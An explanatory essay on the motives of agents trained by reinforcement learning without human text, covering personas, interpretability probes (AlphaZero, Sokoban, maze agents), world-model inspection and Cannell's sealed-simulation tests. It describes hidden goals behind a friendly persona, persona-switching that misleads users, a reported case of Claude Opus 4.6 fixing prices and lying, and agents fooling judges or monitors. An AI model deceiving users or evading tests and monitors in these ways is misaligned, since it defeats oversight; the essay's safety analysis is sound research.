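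These experiments partly answer the objection, but a search over rewards needs its own score, which in both cases came from success in a game. Drives that help an agent succeed among other agents needn't include concern for people. To select for such concern, developers would need realistic people in the simulation and a good measure of how well those people were doing. They would then face much the same problem as the designer of the fitness reward.

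Real people could take part in the training instead. Silver and Sutton observe that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that humans are part of that experience. Dogs are an encouraging example because they grow attached to people without being human. But people bred dogs for thousands of years, so a puppy is born with drives that its ancestors' owners selected.

### Teaching a capable agent about people

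Developers might also train an agent from scratch and then teach it from human books, conversations and recordings. Whether it would acquire a human character would depend partly on how they taught it.

If it only read text for information that helped it earn reward, it would know more about people without learning to act like them.

Developers could instead train the agent's network to predict the next word and then to hold conversations. Predicting people well requires simulating them, so the agent would probably acquire personas as well as a manner of speaking. But because it could already act before this training, it might keep its old policy for acting and use a persona only for talking. In a chat assistant, the character that writes the text also makes the decisions, because everything the assistant does comes out as text.

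Marks and colleagues give three reasons why language models probably keep using personas during post-training. The machinery for simulating characters is flexible enough to handle many different goals and beliefs. Post-training mostly rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. And deep learning tends to adapt what a network already has rather than build something new.

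If RL came first, the third reason would support the opposite conclusion. The network would already have machinery for pursuing goals, none of it learned from humans. The easiest way for the network to predict what a jealous character in a novel will do might be to run its own planner with the character's goal substituted for its own. The agent could then imitate any number of people without changing its original goals.

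Marks and colleagues describe a similar possibility in language models. They suggest that an actor playing Hamlet could distort the part by having Hamlet demand higher pay for actors, and that some other character inside a language model might distort the Assistant in the same way. An agent that acquired its goals first and its friendly persona later seems more likely to become this kind of actor, and its real goals wouldn't have to resemble a person's.

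The effect of telling an agent that it is kind could also depend on when in training it reads this. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues recount, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a language model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. The model could use a description of a speaker to decide how that speaker should talk, but an agent that already has goals might read that it is kind and learn only that people expect it to be.

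Demonstrations would affect the agent's behaviour more directly. Suppose it had learned to take objects out of people's hands, and developers then trained it to copy thousands of recordings of people asking politely. It would start to ask, and with enough recordings it would acquire a prior toward imitating humans. Its old habits might return in situations the recordings didn't cover.

There is little direct evidence on how the order of human data and RL affects an agent's motives, and the related evidence is mixed. When Brown and Young trained maze agents on one target and then another, the order made only a small difference, which suggests later training can change earlier goals. But in 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues found that training an RL agent too heavily on its first experiences could leave it unable to learn properly from later ones, an effect they called primacy bias. Both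 studies used small agents and no human text.

### Can a persona survive heavier RL?

The usual order, with human text first, gives a model a human character to start with, but RL can wear that character away. Developers often limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, as Dreamer 4's developers did to keep it close to the human players. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

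π₀(a) · e^(R(a)/β)

where π₀(a) is the action's probability under the starting policy and R(a) is its reward. A smaller β means heavier RL. Suppose that somebody is holding an object the agent needs. Asking for it or offering a trade earns 1 point, while snatching it is quicker and earns 1.2. A model trained on human text might begin by snatching 1% of the time, and an agent that picks at random among the three would begin at 33%.

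| β | Snatching after a human start | Snatching after a random start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

With light RL, starting from human imitation rather than from scratch makes a very large difference. With heavy RL, both agents nearly always snatch, but only because the reward slightly favours snatching. If it favoured asking, heavier RL would make both agents more polite. A human character therefore needs the most protection where the reward conflicts with ordinary decency.

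It is unclear how much of an actual model's behaviour is new after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data. This suggests that later training mainly brings out abilities a model already has. But in a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues, small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Minder and colleagues found that, in one setting, under 1% of the internal features were specific to the post-trained model.

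Marks and colleagues also report their impression that personas did not become a worse guide to AI assistants during 2025, although post-training grew a great deal that year. Byrnes, by contrast, saw a small but increasing amount of sociopathic behaviour as RL contributed more to what language models can do.

Both could be right, because people can be ruthless too. When somebody asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A greedy human might have done the same. RL may make a model much less kind while leaving its character recognisably human.

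RL could also train a model to use personas for a purpose that none of them has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up. Bob would honestly say that he didn't know, but the user would still come away with a false belief about what the system knows. Making the characters more honest wouldn't prevent this switching, because it doesn't require either of them to lie.

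Marks and colleagues think that longer post-training could make personas matter less, and so could training on work unlike anything people do, such as interpreting industrial sensor or genomic data, or directly running hundreds of factories in different places. They remain unsure, because a model might still draw on what it had read about earlier AI assistants. But the pretraining text would contain few examples of anyone doing such work, so the model would have to learn much of it from reward, as XLand's agents did.

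## Could people tell what such an agent wants?

People could probably tell only part of what such an agent wants. Researchers have found concepts, plans and targets inside small agents trained from scratch, but they usually knew what to look for. A far more capable agent might have an unfamiliar motive and no words to describe it. Developers could also watch how it behaves in a simulation it believes is the whole world, but it might behave differently in a richer world.

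### What is lost without human text

People can get three kinds of evidence about a language model's motives. The model often writes out its reasoning in a human language, as the models that adopted a "bad boy" persona did. It can also answer questions about itself, and its network contains features that match human traits, such as the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

This evidence isn't fully reliable, since written reasoning can leave out what decided an action, and a model can lie about itself. But XLand's agents and DreamerV3 provide no such evidence. Developers could train such an agent to report its goal in a simple code, like the six numbers that specify what AdA should do. However, they could reward accurate reports only if they already knew the agent's actual goal. The agent could learn to repeat the goal it was given, which wouldn't reveal a goal it had learned by mistake, such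 as "go right".

Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect that researchers will still be able to check language models' motives by looking inside them. They apply poorly to agents trained from scratch:

| Reason | In a language model | In an agent trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Motives are familiar | Dangerous behaviour should come from human traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment | It could come from anything that accompanied reward |
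| Examples are plentiful | The network represents its own deception much as it represents deception in human writing, so researchers can use that writing to find it | Researchers have to create their own examples |
| Traits are active | The network may represent the Assistant's traits while playing the part | The network may never represent a goal that doesn't change |

The third reason still partly applies to goal-conditioned agents. An XLand agent has to keep track of which goal it has, much as a network that can play many characters has to keep track of which one it is playing. That may be why researchers could usually tell from the agent's internal activity whether it was in a rewarding state. An agent that always had the same goal wouldn't need such a record. Its goal might exist only in the way its weights turn observations into actions.

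Even for language models, Marks and colleagues caution that current research could make the models look more human than they are, because features kept from pretraining may be easier to find than those learned later. They are also unsure whether models will keep reasoning in readable language or develop "neuralese", a private language that people can't follow. An agent trained from scratch would have no readable language to begin with.

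### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Most of the networks in which researchers had found human concepts had learned from human data. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such concepts also develop without human data.

They wrote each concept as a rule that turns a chess position into a number. "Has both bishops" is 1 or 0, for example, while king safety is a score. Many of the rules came from the chess program Stockfish, and the researchers added 116 of their own. They then ran AlphaZero's network on positions from 100,000 human games and trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept from the network's activity:

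prediction = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activity values in one layer, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. Training penalised large values of w, so the probe had to rely on a small part of the activity. The probe was deliberately simple, because a complicated one might work out the concept for itself instead of finding it in the network. The researchers measured its accuracy on new positions with

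r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Suppose four positions have scores of −2, 0, 0 and 2, and a probe's prediction for each is wrong by 0.5. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared differences from the average add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. A perfect probe would get 1, and one that always predicted the average score would get 0.

The probes predicted Stockfish's overall score poorly early in training, but after 64,000 training steps their r² exceeded 0.75 by the tenth of the network's 20 layers. Many other concepts began to appear around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening moves were also changing quickly. A second training run produced a similar pattern. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without its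 search procedure.

McGrath and colleagues came closest to studying motives when they used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's value function. Early in training, the value function depended mainly on the relative value of each side's pieces. King safety and the pieces' freedom to move became important much later. People can therefore describe roughly how AlphaZero evaluates positions, although it never learned from a human player.

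The researchers examined the probe's worst errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can overlook a capture in progress because its search will deal with it, whereas AlphaZero's network has to take more account of it. A concept in the network can therefore closely resemble a human one but differ from it in particular situations.

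A successful probe shows that the network contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues also failed to find some concepts, many of them about pawns, and they could only look for concepts that somebody had already written down.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people hadn't. The researchers first showed that AlphaZero's games contain patterns missing from human games. They then extracted concepts from its internal activity and chose complex positions to illustrate them. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at solving others of the same kind. People can therefore learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from an agent trained from scratch.

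But the grandmasters had spent their lives studying chess, and things like king safety matter for winning whether the player is a person or AlphaZero. A robot and a person in the same room might have much less in common. A robot indifferent to people could have a detailed concept of a person blocking its path but no concept of a person in pain.

### Plans and targets in smaller networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that learned the game through RL. They found an internal plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level.

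The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before committing to a push. Training had encouraged this habit. An observer who saw only the network's behaviour might have concluded that it was lost.

In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the network's planning method. Its memory contains grids of numbers, called channels, that correspond to the puzzle's squares. A high value at a square in one channel means "if a box gets here, push it right", and other channels do the same for other directions. The network extends a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from their destinations, and negative values mark obstacles.

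In a simplified case, a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach square 5. The network might first mark squares 1 and 4 with "push right", then fill in squares 2 and 3, completing the route from both ends, although nobody programmed it to plan this way.

If researchers could read a robot's plan 50 steps ahead, they might be able to stop the robot before it did any harm, but they still might not know what it wanted. A plan to carry medicine to a patient looks the same whether the robot cares about the patient, the delivery or a reward for being punctual.

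Researchers can learn more about an agent's goal by changing part of its network and watching how it behaves. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) applies this method to an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. The researchers identified 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese's location. When they edited the activity in these channels to indicate a different square, the agent tended to go there, even though the cheese hadn't moved.

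The researchers scored how reliably they could redirect the agent, with 1 meaning that it was certain to follow the path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing a single channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. These edits are stronger evidence than a probe can give, because they show that the channels affect the agent's choices.

Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found, even though the network was small and they knew its target. A safety monitor that watched only those 11 channels could miss part of the goal.

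### Looking at imagined futures

Agents that learn with a world model offer another kind of evidence. In a passage Byrnes quotes, Silver and Sutton write that reasoning in human terms "lessened the need for world models". Agents that rely less on human data would probably rely more on world models, so it would be useful to know how much people could learn from those models about what an agent wants.

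Because DreamerV3's world model can reconstruct images, researchers can display an imagined sequence as a series of pictures, together with the predicted rewards and the value function's estimates. To investigate motives, they could compare futures that differ in only one respect. The following estimates are invented for a delivery robot:

| Imagined future | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Delivers the box while a person walks past safely | 8.2 |
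| Delivers it at the same time but knocks the person over | 8.2 |
| Delivers it two seconds sooner and knocks the person over | 8.3 |
| Stops to avoid the person and delivers the box late | 7.1 |

The first two futures have the same value, which suggests that the robot places no value on the person's safety. The third suggests that the robot would knock somebody over to save two seconds. Researchers could discover this without letting the robot near a person, if the world model could simulate such an accident accurately.

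The pictures would still leave a lot out. DreamerV3's imagined sequences are too short to show how the robot might expect to gain something next week by deceiving its owner. DreamerV3 also uses these sequences only for training. When it acts, its policy chooses actions directly, so the pictures don't show it comparing options. And the value function may not match the policy, as happened in the CoinRun agents.

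The world models of some newer agents don't produce pictures. Researchers could train a separate network to turn the models' predictions into pictures, but it might add plausible details that the agent's model didn't contain.

### Watching agents in a sealed world

If developers can't read an agent's motives directly, they can test what it does when it has a chance to behave badly. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, warns that language models have become so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to test how the models act when they think nobody is watching. An agent trained from scratch could be easier to test, because it would never have read about AI, computers or safety tests.

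Jacob Cannell proposed a test of this kind in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), or "LOVE in a simbox is all you need". A simbox is a simulated world that contains no knowledge of the world outside. Its agents grow up together and have to cooperate and compete to survive. Human judges score each agent's altruism, meaning how far it acts as the other agents would want it to. The agents never receive these scores, so they can't learn to please the judges.

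Cannell would give the agents magic instead of modern technology, so that they could have equivalents of nuclear weapons and other dangerous inventions without learning what a computer is. In the final test, one agent gains enough power to either sacrifice its life to revive all the other agents and give them lasting power, or rule the world forever, leaving them worse off. The developers could also copy the other agents out of several such worlds and ask which world they would prefer to live in.

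Religion could spoil the test, because an agent that expected a god to judge it after death would have a selfish reason to be kind. Cannell therefore wants worlds without such beliefs, or with gods who judge people on something unrelated to kindness. He admits this could be difficult, because human societies have repeatedly come to believe in divine judgement.

A very capable agent might also manipulate its judges. *review love in a simbox* (2022) asks whether it could do this by sending messages through whatever the developers use to examine the results. Cannell answers that the simulation wouldn't have enough computing power for such an agent, and that even a genius needs a civilisation's knowledge to become dangerous. He suggests that someone with Einstein's abilities, raised in a village around 400 BCE, might at best have become another Plato.

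Cannell's judges could also look inside the agents' minds, but he expects those agents to have inner monologues that people can follow. Agents trained without human language would be less likely to suspect a test but harder for the judges to understand. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, could face this tradeoff if it tested its agents in the environment it plans to build.

Keeping the scores from the agents doesn't remove every incentive to look good, because developers would use them to decide which designs to keep. Suppose that 1% of designs produce truly altruistic agents, and that the test passes 99% of these and 5% of the others. Among the designs that pass, the altruistic share is

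(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

Most of the designs that passed would then have fooled the judges. A second test with the same error rates would raise the share that hadn't fooled them to 80%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. A design that fooled the judges in one magical kingdom might well fool them in another.

### Would the behaviour carry over?

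The main objection to Cannell's proposal is that an agent may behave well in the simulation and badly in the real world. Judges who watched the CoinRun agents only in their training levels would have wrongly concluded that the agents wanted the coin, and they wouldn't have discovered the mistake by watching more of the same levels.

More tests help find problems that can occur in the simulation. If an agent behaves badly in one situation in 1,000, the chance that it passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if it would misbehave only when it could copy itself to another computer, any number of tests in a simulated world without computers might never reveal the problem.

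Cannell replies that the details of a world's physics matter little, because intelligence and altruism don't depend on them. A designer could, for example, invent a spell that lets an agent duplicate itself. This is a good answer for dangers that designers can foresee, but a weaker one for opportunities that only a more capable agent would notice. Cannell's own argument for safety also depends on limiting what the agents know and can do.

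The agent that entered the real world might also be a different one from the agent that passed the test. Cannell mainly wants to test designs, which developers would then use to train new agents outside the simulation. Different experiences could give a new agent different goals, even with the same learning algorithm and reward function.

How well a motive carries over to a new environment may depend on where it came from. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes and Cannell disagree about why people want social status. Byrnes thinks evolution built this desire into the brain, while Cannell thinks children learn it because they find out early that other people's beliefs affect what they can do. An agent's kindness would be more likely to survive in a new environment if it came directly from the reward function. An agent that learned to be kind because its neighbours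 rewarded kindness might stop once it no longer needed them.

Built-in drives can fail too. Byrnes points out that people couldn't evolve a drive for whatever would be most useful to them, so they evolved rough substitutes such as a fear of heights. He warns, "Approximations tend to come apart in new environments". For example, a reward for helping simulated villagers might substitute well for concern about others in the village but poorly in a city where people look and act differently.

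Simulations could still help researchers look inside agents. The simulator could record what each agent saw and did, so researchers could collect thousands of cases in which one agent hid food and then led another away from it. They could use these cases to train probes for deception, much as McGrath and colleagues used chess positions. The cases would replace some of the examples that human writing provides for language models. But the probes would have to work in the real world, where the agent might deceive people in ways that no simulated agent had tried.

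Developers could check this by teaching the agent about the outside world a little at a time and watching for changes in its behaviour and internal activity. But the lessons would eventually have to include computers, simulations and the people who build them. The agent could then suspect that it was being tested, and its good behaviour would become harder to interpret.
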